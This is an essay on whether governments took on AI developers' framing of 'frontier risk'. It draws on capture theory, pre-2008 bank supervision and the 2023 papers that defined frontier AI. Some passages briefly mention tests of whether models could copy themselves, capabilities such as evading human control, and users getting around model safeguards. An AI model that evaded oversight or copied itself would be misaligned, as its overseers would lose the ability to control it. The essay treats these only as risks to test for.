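# Cognitive capture in AI regulation: did officials adopt developers' idea of frontier risk?

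## What cognitive capture means and how to look for it

Cognitive capture occurs when officials understand a problem through the concepts and interests of the industry they regulate. It can happen without bribery or bad faith. Economists adopted the term to explain how central banks and supervisors behaved around the financial crisis of 2007–2008, and critics of AI policy now apply it to governments' dealings with the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Since 2023 many governments have organised their oversight of AI around those models, the dangerous capabilities they might have, and testing before release, all ideas that AI developers helped to shape.

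On 2 June 2026, for example, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides when an AI model counts as a "covered frontier model", with the help of classified tests of hacking ability. Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing. Trump told officials to design the arrangement with developers.

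Oversight here means testing the most capable models shortly before release. A government could have started instead with the hospitals and employers that use AI, or with who pays when a model does damage. Whose idea was it to start by testing models? The answer may not matter much if the idea is sound, but it matters a good deal if the idea suits developers and leaves out remedies that would cost them more.

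### Capture by money and capture by ideas

Regulatory capture is an older and broader idea than cognitive capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the regulated industry, through the industry's intent and action. They say anyone alleging capture must give an account of the public interest that evidence could refute, show that policy shifted away from that interest, and show that the industry acted deliberately and strongly enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift. Showing that companies had a motive or profited from a rule is not enough.

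Carpenter and Moss's favourite cautionary example is a letter that Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president in 1892. Olney advised him not to seek repeal of the law that had created the federal railroad commission, predicting that the older the commission got, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter proves only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected, although generations of scholars have quoted it as proof that the railroads captured their regulator. Finding out what the commission went on to do requires separate evidence.

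Capture can make rules stricter or weaker. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 theory, established firms obtain strict regulation because it keeps new competitors out. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. In AI, critics allege both kinds, sometimes about the same law. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. It is strong if the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement, and weak if the industry has shaped the rules in its favor but they still do more good than harm. A testing regime that developers had softened could easily be a case of weak capture.

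Most research on capture has dealt with material influence, such as campaign donations, threats and the prospect of a well-paid job. An official might weaken a testing rule because a developer has promised her a post. A colleague might write the same rule because nearly every expert he met that year worked for a developer, and no other rule occurred to him. An ethics code might stop the first official, but it would not stop the second, who believes he is serving the public.

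Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, gives the fullest account of how the second case comes about. He calls the process cultural capture and traces it to shared identity, deference to status and social relationships. He also quotes the economist Willem Buiter, who described officials "internalising, as if by osmosis" the objectives, interests and perception of reality of those they regulate. An official may largely share developers' perception of reality and still want to constrain them, so a shared vocabulary is rather weak evidence that officials have taken on the industry's interests.

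How far this counts as capture is disputed. Carpenter and Moss hold the cultural kind to the same tests as any other: a change in the intellectual climate qualifies only if it harms the public and firms deliberately brought it about. Kwak accepts that his cases will often fall short of that. He concedes, too, that in most of them nobody will be able to prove that cultural influence decided the outcome, because people always have several reasons for what they believe. His answer is practical: a government that guards only against material self-interest leaves every other channel open. The sensible course is to treat the two as separate findings. Officials might think entirely in an industry's terms without the public losing by it, and an industry might capture a regulator who privately disagrees with everything it says. (Some critics cast the net wider still: Birhane, Angius and colleagues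 (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, treat influence over universities and the press as a distinct "epistemic" capture.)

### The concepts at issue

*Frontier AI* usually means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but some definitions instead cover models capable enough to endanger public safety. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists the rival criteria and concludes that no agreed definition exists. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, uses a relative test, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) quotes and largely follows: a frontier model outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. If one company releases model A in January and a rival releases the stronger model B in March, A stops being a frontier model the following March, when B has been in wide use for a year, even though A hasn't changed.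 Trump's order instead tests for hacking ability, so a model that passes the threshold still passes it after better models appear. A relative definition will always cover the industry's leaders, while one based on danger might cover no models, or dozens once the ability becomes common.

A *capability threshold* is a stated level of dangerous ability that triggers extra safeguards. A developer might decide, for instance, that if a model can guide someone with ordinary laboratory training through making a dangerous pathogen, it will not release the model without new protections against that use. Companies publish these commitments in safety frameworks, policies that set out which thresholds they watch for and what they will do when a model reaches one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a non-profit that tests AI models, listed twelve developers with such a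 policy, including OpenAI, Amazon and the Korean company Naver. The 2026 order uses the same concept, but an intelligence official picks the threshold instead of the developer.

*Pre-deployment evaluation* is testing a model for dangerous abilities before its release. For example, a tester might give the model a program with a known security hole and see whether it can find the hole and break in. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, does much of this work. It has voluntary agreements with major developers to test for cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute also tests by agreement with developers and has no statutory power to require tests, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Both are AI safety institutes, government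 bodies that study advanced models, usually without power to enforce rules.

Lawmakers deciding which models to examine have often started with a *compute threshold*, an amount of training computation above which a model falls under a rule. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single piece of arithmetic. The threshold applies to the total over the whole training run, regardless of the computer's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer would need about 1,000 of those chips running at full speed for a year to reach that figure, or 10,000 for a little over five weeks. President Biden's 2023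 executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

Heim and Koessler defend using compute as a proxy for danger, but only as a first filter. Compute tends to rise with a model's abilities, regulators can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it. They want closer tests of a model's abilities to decide which safeguards it needs. Any compute threshold is somewhat arbitrary because, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes, most risks vary continuously. Compute has also become a weaker proxy. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point to OpenAI's o1 of September 2024, which improves when it has more computing time to work on an answer. A count of training operations misses that improvement. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at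 coding and mathematics, yet it would almost certainly have fallen below a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations.

It can be hard to sort an idea into "industry" or "independent", even when the idea is how to measure training compute. Heim and Koessler worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford. When they found no standard way to measure training compute, they recommended guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association. This was not scandalous, since somebody had to write the guidance and developers know how training runs work.

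### What else a government could do

Rules of this kind are mostly model-level rules, which attach duties to a model and its developer whatever people use the model for. The main alternatives base duties on something other than the model.

A *use-based rule* attaches duties to a particular use of AI. For example, an employer that screens job applicants with AI might have to check the results for discrimination, whichever model the software uses. Supporters argue that this leaves developers free to experiment. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that use-based rules can burden the whole economy more than model-level rules do, because every business that adopts AI has to comply.

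*Liability* lets people who suffer harm sue for compensation. A court decides afterwards whether a developer or user must pay, so officials don't have to work out in advance which abilities are dangerous. The prospect of paying gives companies a reason to take care.

A *structural remedy* changes who owns or controls an industry. A competition authority might block a merger between a cloud provider and an AI developer, or make a company separate the two businesses. A government might also build public computing facilities. These remedies address concentrated power, which may remain even if each model is safe.

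Governments can combine all of these. The worry about cognitive capture is that one way of posing the problem pushes the others out of view. Political scientists call this *framing*, which means selecting some features of a problem so that one diagnosis and one remedy seem natural. For example, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses compute thresholds at length and sets copyright, liability and antitrust aside in a single sentence. This is harmless in a paper, which has to limit its subject, but a legislature that drew the same boundary without noticing would have made a large decision by accident.

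### Borrowing an idea is not capture

Developers build the models and usually see them fail first, so we should expect some useful concepts to come from them. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, call some industry participation inevitable and desirable, especially where it gives regulators technical knowledge they lack. Officials may also have taken a concept from independent safety researchers who reached it before the companies did, or looked at the evidence and concluded that the danger was real. An accusation of capture can also be a lobbying tool, and Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies that have made it.

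A concept can be right, though, and still leave things out. A threshold for help with biological weapons may track a real danger very well without covering unfair hiring software or the price of cloud computing. Whether that omission harms the public depends on what the public interest is, and people disagree widely about that. Wei and colleagues asked experts in 17 interviews what regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve, and collected 14 goals. Nearly everyone named preventing harm, but only a few named any one of the others.

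Nobody can directly observe what officials believe, so the evidence has to come from what people wrote, whom they met and what they did next. Five questions help to find it. The answers can show how an idea spread and whose interests it served, but judging whether the resulting policy was bad requires a separate argument.

1. **Who formulated the concept first?** If academics or civil servants had it before the developers, the simplest version of the charge fails. Dates alone can mislead, since researchers move between universities, charities and companies, and often write together.

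2. **By what route did it reach officials?** A company's submission that reappears in a bill is stronger evidence than a phrase that was already in general use. The route also bears on intent, which Carpenter and Moss require: did developers set out to place the idea, or did officials come looking for it?

3. **What alternative was on the table, and what became of it?** A concept cannot crowd out a proposal that nobody had made. Where a serious rival did exist, it may have failed for reasons unconnected with framing, such as cost, a lost vote or an adverse court ruling.

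4. **Did developers welcome or fight the resulting rule?** A welcome is ambiguous, because a company may support a rule that is wise, one that is toothless or one that mainly hurts its competitors. Opposition counts against capture, but less than it first appears to. Companies can fight hard over how strict a threshold should be while everyone in the room takes for granted that a threshold is the thing to argue about.

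5. **Did officials later depart from it?** Officials who had absorbed an industry's view should be slow to give it up when the evidence or the government changes. A quick reversal suggests that they held the idea loosely, or for convenience. It matters where they went next, however, since officials who drop one group of companies' framing may simply have picked up another's.

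## Bank supervision before 2008 and the theory of cultural capture

American regulators spent much of the two decades before the financial crisis of 2007–2008 loosening the rules on banks, and several of their decisions helped make the crisis worse. Kwak, a law professor, thinks many of these officials sincerely believed that freer banks would serve the public. He proposed the theory of cultural capture to explain how they came to believe it.

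### What the regulators did

Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank in 1992 over its credit card late fees, which on one of her cards were $15 for each month she paid late. She argued that California law forbade them. Citibank ran its card business from South Dakota, which allowed them, and a federal law of 1864 lets a national bank charge customers in any state the "interest" that its home state permits. The courts therefore had to decide whether late fees were interest. In March 1995, while the case was under way, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, proposed a rule that defined them as interest. It adopted the rule in February 1996, and the Comptroller supported Citibank in the Justice Department's *Brief for the United States and the Comptroller of the Currency*.

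In *Smiley v. Citibank (South Dakota), N.A.* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously deferred to the OCC's rule as a reasonable reading of an ambiguous word. The justices thought it irrelevant that lawsuits, including Smiley's own, had prompted the agency to write the rule. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia had filed in support of Smiley, and fourteen states in support of Citibank.

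Kwak sees the intervention as part of a long campaign to free national banks from state law, but the case alone is weaker evidence than it first appears. A federal appeals court had already endorsed the banks' reading in 1992, and a California trial court had dismissed Smiley's claims before the OCC proposed anything. Kwak concedes that the OCC might simply have been interpreting the statute. The OCC's position also had a respectable public-interest argument behind it, since a bank that doesn't have to follow fifty sets of fee rules may be able to lend more cheaply.

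In 2003 the OCC proposed rules that would override many more state laws, including some against predatory lending. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), in *OCC Preemption Rulemaking* (2005), analysed the roughly 2,700 letters the OCC received about the main proposal. About 83% were form letters against it, many from estate agents worried about licensing. Of the 373 individually written letters, 85% opposed the proposal and 10% favoured it. The OCC made some changes, such as adding a reference to the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices, but it kept its position on overriding state law and issued the final rules in January 2004. GAO also found that the OCC had sent its drafts to the state supervisors' association only a few days before publishing them.

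An agency doesn't have to follow the majority of responses to a consultation, and the majority can be wrong. But the officials had read the objections in the letters, so ignorance cannot explain why they gave more weight to the banks' case for a single national standard.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made a different kind of concession in 2004. It let the largest investment banks use their own statistical models of financial risk to calculate their net capital, the cushion of funds that a securities firm must keep against losses. If a bank's model rated its investments as safer, the bank could hold less capital against them and borrow more. The SEC gained new oversight powers in exchange, but according to Kwak it hardly used them. He describes the change as giving banks more flexibility to borrow, which does not establish how much they then borrowed because of it.

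The programme was voluntary. After the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), a report by the SEC's Office of Inspector General, criticised the agency's supervision. The SEC then ended the programme. Its chairman, Christopher Cox, said recent months had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work" (American Banker, *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report*). Regulators face a similar problem when they judge AI developers by tests the developers run on their own models.

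At the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole conference in August 2008, the economist Willem Buiter used the phrase "cognitive regulatory capture" to help explain the Fed's response to the financial crisis. He cited an emergency interest-rate cut of three-quarters of a percentage point that January, just after European share prices fell, and a set of lending schemes in which the borrower's own clearing bank valued the securities pledged. Buiter thought the Fed had taken on Wall Street's fears as its own. He acknowledged that this is difficult to establish, since falling share prices can also signal a weaker economy, and a central banker with no sympathy for Wall Street might cut rates for that reason. Kwak notes that Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's Financial Services Authority, later used "cognitive capture" to describe supervisors who worked with a bank to solve problems instead of enforcing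 the rules.

### Identity, status and relationships

Buiter offered a diagnosis and only a sketch of the mechanism. Kwak fills it in with experiments from psychology and economics.

He begins with identity, arguing that people trust those they see as members of their own group. The Swiss army's joint officer training programme assigned trainees to platoons at random, and researchers found that trainees were more trusting and more trustworthy with members of their own platoon than with others. Random assignment rules out the explanation that platoon-mates trusted each other because they were already alike.

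Bank regulators had much in common with bank lobbyists. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists, and even a regulator with no wish to change jobs could easily imagine working as one. Regulators' ideas of their own role also mattered. Before 2010 no federal bank regulator had consumer protection as its main task, so few people joined one to protect borrowers. Kwak describes a visit in 2010 by staff of the new consumer bureau to a large financial institution. An employee of the bank's regulator told one of its executives, "No, I'm one of you," when the executive introduced himself, thinking the employee was one of the visitors.

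People also defer to those of higher status, even when that status has little basis. In one experiment, researchers gave participants a trivia quiz and then declared some of them "stars". The participants thought this depended on their scores, but it was effectively random. They then played a game in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The stars received better offers than the other participants.

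Bankers had money and glamour, and by the 1990s they also had advanced mathematics. Suppose a supervisor had to decide whether banks could use statistical models to set their capital. The old international rules treated every mortgage as exactly half as risky as every commercial loan, which everyone knew was wrong. Famous economists supported the new approach, though nobody had tested it in practice and the supervisor might not follow the mathematics. It was reasonable to give the economists some trust, since expert endorsement is some evidence. Kwak argues that supervisors were also drawn to side with them because doing so felt sophisticated, which had nothing to do with whether the economists were right.

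Some testimony comes from inside the New York Fed, which in 2009 asked David Beim of Columbia University to examine how it supervised banks. He wrote that a number of people believed supervisors had shown "excessive deference to banks", according to ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. This is decent evidence that supervisors deferred, but they could have done so out of habit or caution rather than admiration.

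Finally, people care what those they will see again think of them. A study of supermarket cashiers found that a cashier's speed depended on the speed of the colleagues directly behind her, who could see her work. The effect disappeared if their shifts seldom overlapped. Financial regulators met with the industry often. Early in 2011 Gary Gensler, who ran the US derivatives regulator, said his agency had held 475 meetings in five months, probably more than 90% of them with large institutions or corporations. A coalition of hundreds of reform groups had fought hard in Congress over the 2010 financial reform law but could not match the banks' presence once the agencies began writing the detailed rules.

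Most of this evidence comes from people playing for small stakes, and none of the experiments involved regulators. Kwak extends the findings by analogy to trained officials with legal duties, which is reasonable but needs a test on actual supervisors.

### A survey of Dutch supervisors

In *I just cannot get you out of my head*, Veltrop and de Haan (2014), who worked at the Dutch central bank, surveyed supervisors there and at the country's financial conduct authority, and analysed answers from 254 people. Respondents had worked in finance for an average of 4.9 years before becoming supervisors. The survey measured identification with the industry by asking how far people agreed with six statements, such as "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult". Other statements measured how strongly people identified with the profession of supervisor and how well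 they did their job.

Supervisors who had worked in finance longer identified with the industry more. About six extra years, one standard deviation, went with an increase of 0.18 standard deviations in identification (standardised coefficient β = .18). Stronger identification went with lower task performance (β = −.17). Multiplying the two coefficients gives an indirect effect of industry background on performance of about −.03, which is statistically distinguishable from zero but tiny.

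Professional identity seemed to offer some protection. The indirect effect was −.07 among people who identified weakly as supervisors and −.01, which could easily be due to chance, among those who identified strongly.

The study's evidence on performance is weak. The survey was anonymous, so Veltrop and de Haan could not get ratings from managers and instead asked supervisors to rate themselves as they thought their boss would. These ratings averaged 6.06 out of 7 and correlated only weakly (.17) with the formal appraisals that supervisors reported. The simple correlation between identification and performance was just −.05, and the stronger result depends on holding professional identity constant.

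A deeper problem is that officials can do their assigned duties well without being tough on banks. In a thoroughly captured agency, a boss might give top marks to an inspector who never troubles anyone. The survey is therefore fairly good evidence that people bring an attachment to their old industry into government, but poor evidence about how that attachment affects their decisions.

### Five conditions, and how AI fits them

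Kwak lists five conditions that should make cultural capture matter more, and he told ProMarket that technology was a likely candidate. AI oversight meets some of these conditions better than others.

- The industry's representatives resemble its regulators. This is plausible for government bodies that test models, because they need people with the skills that developers hire for, and staff do move between the two. It is less plausible for legislators, most of whom have no technical training.

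- The industry has a social purpose that regulators can share. Banks had wider home ownership, which both the Clinton and Bush administrations loved. AI developers can offer scientific progress and national strength. Those that warn about catastrophic risk offer something banks never did, a chance for officials to join them in preventing a disaster. The condition is met, perhaps more fully than in finance.

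- The industry has high social, cultural or intellectual status. Leading developers have wealth and technical prestige, as Wall Street did. Admiration for technology companies has its limits, though, and Kwak had already noticed a backlash against Silicon Valley. University researchers have intellectual standing of their own and can lend it to the companies' critics.

- Industry and regulators have many social connections. Testing by voluntary agreement, the usual arrangement in the United States and Britain, requires regular contact with developers. It does not follow that officials know developers better than they know independent researchers or civil society groups.

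- The issues are technically complex, and it is unclear who benefits from each option. AI oversight meets this condition most clearly. An official choosing between two capability thresholds may be unable to tell which is safer, let alone which company it would help.

These conditions show where to look for cultural capture, but an agency could meet all five without its officials conceding anything. Complexity would lead even an uncaptured official to consult developers, because they know things she needs to know.

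### Why keep a theory that can rarely be proved?

Kwak concedes that cultural capture will usually be impossible to prove, because nobody can separate regulators' motives by repeating a banking rulemaking and changing only how impressive the bankers are. In a blog post, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, he wrote that the hard part was telling cultural capture apart from "plain old ideology".

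In finance, ideology explains a good deal. Academic economics seemed to support free financial markets, think tanks promoted them, and presidents from Reagan onwards appointed officials who wanted deregulation before they arrived in Washington. Kwak claims only that culture probably "lent a helping hand", not that it was the main cause.

Kwak has two main reasons for keeping the theory even though cultural capture is hard to prove. Ordinary capture is also hard to prove, since officials always give some public-spirited justification for what they do, and nobody proposes to ignore bribery on that account. Industries also have every incentive to use whatever influence works, whether or not scholars can measure it. A government might reasonably decide to police only money and jobs, but Kwak thinks it should make that choice consciously, not by default.

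This argument supports precautions against cultural capture, but claiming that capture produced a particular AI law requires evidence about that law. A public body can guard against a bias it only suspects, much as a court asks a judge to step aside from a friend's case without proving that the friendship would have affected the verdict.

### Remedies

Most of Kwak's precautions adapt existing defences against ordinary capture. An agency could have a public advocate who argues for consumers in its proceedings. It could lengthen the period during which former staff may not lobby it. Outside reviewers with different loyalties and friends, such as a board of academics or the White House office that checks federal regulations, could examine the evidence behind a decision.

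Outside criticism can fail to change policy. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, one of the world's leading finance scholars, told the Fed's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the global system less stable. Donald Kohn, a Fed governor, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, criticised him strongly, and Fed policy did not change. This is slightly awkward for Kwak's theory, since Rajan had high status himself. Status apparently helps most when the audience already likes the message.

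Kwak therefore also suggests appointing devil's advocates inside the agency. He cites an experiment in which people playing plaintiffs and defendants listed the weaknesses in their own side's case, which removed their self-serving bias and made it easier for them to settle. An AI agency could similarly assign one official to argue that a proposed capability threshold is the wrong tool, not merely that the number is too high.

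In their Dutch study, Veltrop and de Haan found no sign that supervisors identify less with the industry the longer they are in the job, and they doubt that cooling-off periods or staff rotation would do much about the revolving door. They would rather strengthen supervisors' professional identity through training and professional associations. This would let agencies keep hiring people who understand the industry, but the proposal rests on the weaker half of the study.

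Kwak later put more weight on simple laws. He told ProMarket that a fixed limit on a bank's assets would leave no judgement calls for the industry to influence. This is also an argument for compute thresholds in AI regulation. A count of training operations is a crude measure of danger, but developers would find it harder to persuade an official to disregard a number in a statute than to change her opinion of a test result.

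Kwak recognises that close relationships with industry also help agencies obtain information and cooperation. Any remedy that keeps regulators at a distance from the firms they oversee makes both harder to get, and AI agencies are short of both.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Banks mostly wanted looser rules, whereas some AI developers ask governments for new ones. This changes what counts as evidence of capture. Kwak could compare the SEC's 2004 decision with the stricter capital rule it replaced. Many AI rules replace nothing, so comparing them with what came before makes almost any of them look like a defeat for the industry. The useful comparison is with the other rules the government could have adopted at the time. A developer might sincerely want a testing requirement and also prefer it to a law that made the company pay for the damage its models cause.

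Bank regulators also had strong legal powers that they often declined to use, which needs explaining. Most AI safety institutes have no power to compel developers to do anything. When their staff rely on a company's goodwill, the reason may be the law rather than their outlook.

The banks faced little organised opposition during the housing boom, when easy lending seemed to be helping people buy homes. Technology companies often have powerful opponents. Kwak gives the example of the telecoms companies that fought them over equal treatment of internet traffic. An official who hears from several well-funded sides is less likely to treat one side's view as complete, although all of those sides may be companies.

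Critics of bank regulation could also point to the 2008 crisis, but Kwak warned against inferring too much from the outcome, because a sensible risk can turn out badly. He asked instead whether the policies were against the public interest "as knowable at the time". AI policy has had no comparable crisis, so critics can judge it only by Kwak's standard.

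## How "frontier AI" became an official term in 2023

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. By September it had renamed the taskforce after "frontier AI", and in November it hosted an international summit on the subject. Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI who took part in the summit, complained that the government had "let the AI industry set the agenda". He wrote that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk, asked for a source. He said the first proper definition he could find came from a paper with a few OpenAI co-authors, "but predominantly others".

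Their exchange prompted a blogger to trace the phrase's history in Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023). The blogger found it in news reports from around 2018, many of them Chinese. In March 2018, China's science minister promised to train experts for "key and frontier AI-related science issues". Chinese researchers used it in 2019 papers on medicine and finance. In these early uses it meant the cutting edge, so Stilgoe was wrong about the phrase. He had a better case about the definition, which dates from 2023 and ties the word to danger.

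### Two papers and their authors

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) proposed testing general-purpose models for abilities that could cause harm on a very large scale, such as tens of thousands of deaths. It listed nine kinds of ability, including hacking, acquiring weapons and spreading copies of the model. It also proposed testing whether a model was inclined to use such abilities harmfully. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had already tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could copy themselves, before either was widely released.

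The May paper "loosely" defined frontier models as those that were roughly as capable as the best existing models, or more so, and differed from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. Shevlane and colleagues set aside "structural" risks, which depend heavily on how AI interacts with social, political and economic forces, because testing a model reveals less about them. Leaving these risks out is sensible in a paper about testing, but a government that took its list of AI risks from the paper would miss most of what competition authorities worry about.

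*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) appeared on 6 July with the definition that Ó hÉigeartaigh had found. The two papers have seven authors in common. The table sorts all the authors by the employers they listed.

| | Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 13: Google DeepMind (10), OpenAI (2), Anthropic (1) | 7: OpenAI (3), Google DeepMind (2), Microsoft (1), Cohere For AI (1) |
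| Universities and non-profits | 8: Centre for the Governance of AI (2), Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Alignment Research Center, and the universities of Toronto, Oxford, Cambridge and Montréal | 13: Centre for the Governance of AI (4, two of them also at universities), Center for a New American Security, Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Centre for International Governance Innovation, Andrew W. Marshall Foundation, Collective Intelligence Project, and the universities of Cambridge, Washington, Toronto and Harvard |
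| Partly tied to OpenAI | None | 2: a Toronto professor also affiliated with OpenAI, and a Harvard researcher who worked on the paper as an OpenAI contractor |
| Law firm | None | 2: Akin Gump |
| Total | 21 | 24 |

Ó hÉigeartaigh was right about the July paper by headcount, since company staff made up fewer than a third of its authors. But the count somewhat understates the companies' role. Two of the three people credited with the largest contributions, including writing and research, were Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI. The third was Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI. OpenAI also published the paper on its own website at the same time. However, according to a note in the paper, being listed as an author does not imply agreement with every claim, let alone endorsement by the author's employer.

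The authors belonged to a small community that spanned companies, charities and universities, so neither "industry" nor "independent researchers" describes them very well. In February 2023 Leung had co-organised a workshop on testing for dangerous capabilities, and Shevlane and colleagues thanked its participants. An OpenAI employee and a Cambridge academic would have described this community's views in much the same way. Kwak would expect ideas to spread through relationships in this sort of setting, though people who study the same problem also tend to know each other.

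The May paper explicitly told frontier developers to "educate policymakers" and to take part in setting standards, so that governments could write any rules they eventually needed. This shows an intention to shape officials' thinking, but Carpenter and Moss's test for capture also requires an intention to steer policy towards the industry's interests and away from the public's. The same page advised governments to require outside audits and to make clear that models posing extreme risks should not be deployed. Companies seeking light regulation would be unlikely to ask for this.

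### What the July paper proposed

Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models as powerful foundation models that might have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Their examples of dangerous capabilities included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control. They thought three features made frontier models hard to regulate.

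- **Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly.** A model's average performance improves smoothly as developers add computing power, but particular skills, such as answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes improved suddenly. Critics reply that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Anderljung and colleagues answer that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter: people care whether a self-driving car crashes, not how nearly it avoided crashing.

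- **Developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release.** Users keep finding prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The same skill may also be useful or harmful depending on context that the developer cannot see, as when a propagandist uses a copywriting tool.

- **Models spread quickly.** Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week people had posted it on several websites without permission. A regulator cannot recall a model once criminals have copies.

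The paper bases its case for model-level rules on these features. A government might regulate AI in hospitals, banks and police forces, but if a model turns out to be good at designing pathogens, someone could misuse it at home, outside any regulated sector. Anderljung and colleagues considered sector rules valuable but expected them to miss some of the worst risks. They acknowledged that their own approach relies on frontier models being expensive to build. If millions of people could afford to build them, governments might do better to regulate uses and prepare defences.

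They then proposed three building blocks for regulation: a process for writing safety standards, ways for governments to see what developers were doing (such as mandatory reporting and whistleblower protection), and a way to make developers comply. They thought compliance could begin with voluntary certification, but expected that to be insufficient. Stronger options were a regulator that could impose penalties, or a required licence to release a frontier model and perhaps even to develop one. They compared release licences to the approval of new drugs.

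The first safety standards would have four parts. A developer would assess a model for dangerous abilities and for how reliably people can control it. Outside experts would examine it too. The results would determine the terms of release. For example, an assistant that helps design vaccines but might also help someone design a pathogen could be released with strict safeguards, while one that could create a pandemic on its own should not be released at all. After release, the developer would watch for new information and repeat the assessment, perhaps every three months.

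The paper also warned that, because so much expertise sits in private companies, there was a continuing risk of capture, in which rules informed by that expertise would favour industry "to the detriment of society". It recommended consulting academics and civil society before implementing any of its proposals, and suggested cooling-off periods for departing officials. It did not present frontier rules as sufficient, and called on governments to deal urgently with the harms of existing AI as well. The paper was open about the risk of capture, but that does not show that officials who read it were safe from it.

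### From the papers to official documents

The term spread quickly after 6 July. The White House used it that month in a document on voluntary commitments by AI developers. On 26 July, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum. The British taskforce then adopted the term in its new name.

The clearest evidence of borrowing comes from Britain. On 10 July, Anderljung and two colleagues, Jonas Schuett and Robert Trager, summarised the paper on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI. Their slightly different definition described models with capabilities "sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security". Making Science Public found that the British government used the same words in September to explain the new name. The immediate source was therefore almost certainly a blog post by three people who did not work for AI companies, though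 OpenAI staff had helped to write the paper it summarised. This is close to the textual evidence that would support a charge of capture, but the wording came from a non-profit rather than a developer.

By 31 October 2023, an Associated Press story in The Star, *Cutting-edge AI raises fears about risks to humanity*, had called frontier AI "the latest buzzword". Representatives of 28 countries attended the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November and agreed to support research on AI safety, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The Bletchley Declaration and the safety of frontier AI*.

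Officials could use the term "frontier AI" without accepting all the ideas associated with it. In *Future risks of frontier AI*, a paper for the summit, the UK government wrote that it could not rule out an existential threat from future models, but added that "many experts see this as highly unlikely". This caveat suggests that officials had not simply adopted other people's alarm. The idea also appeared under another name. President Biden's executive order of 30 October called such models "dual-use foundation models", as the lawyer Katherine Forrest notes in *The Knowns and Unknowns of Crossing the AI Frontier*. Counting appearances of "frontier" is therefore a poor measure of influence.

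Several proposals in the July paper by Anderljung and colleagues soon had official counterparts. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier developers, discusses requirements such as testing for dangerous capabilities and adopting safety and security measures. It cites the July paper along with three official texts, which are the British guidance *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, the EU's AI Act and Biden's order. The order's reporting threshold of 10²⁶ training operations also matches an example figure in the July paper. This may reflect the paper's influence, but 10²⁶ was a round number probably just above the training compute of any existing model, so someone who had never read the paper might have picked it to cover only the next generation.

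Licensing gained much less acceptance. Trump's 2026 order, for example, does not authorise it. A critic could say that governments kept the proposals that burdened developers least and dropped the strongest one. The pattern fits that reading, but it also fits ordinary caution, and Anderljung and colleagues had said that licensing could be excessive for the models of 2023. What happened to licensing in each country is better evidence of governments' reasons than its absence from a final text.

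### The most advanced models or the most dangerous?

The May and July papers used "frontier" in different senses. Shevlane and colleagues based the term mainly on how a model ranked against others, while Anderljung and colleagues based it on how dangerous the model could be. A model can qualify as frontier in either sense without qualifying in the other.

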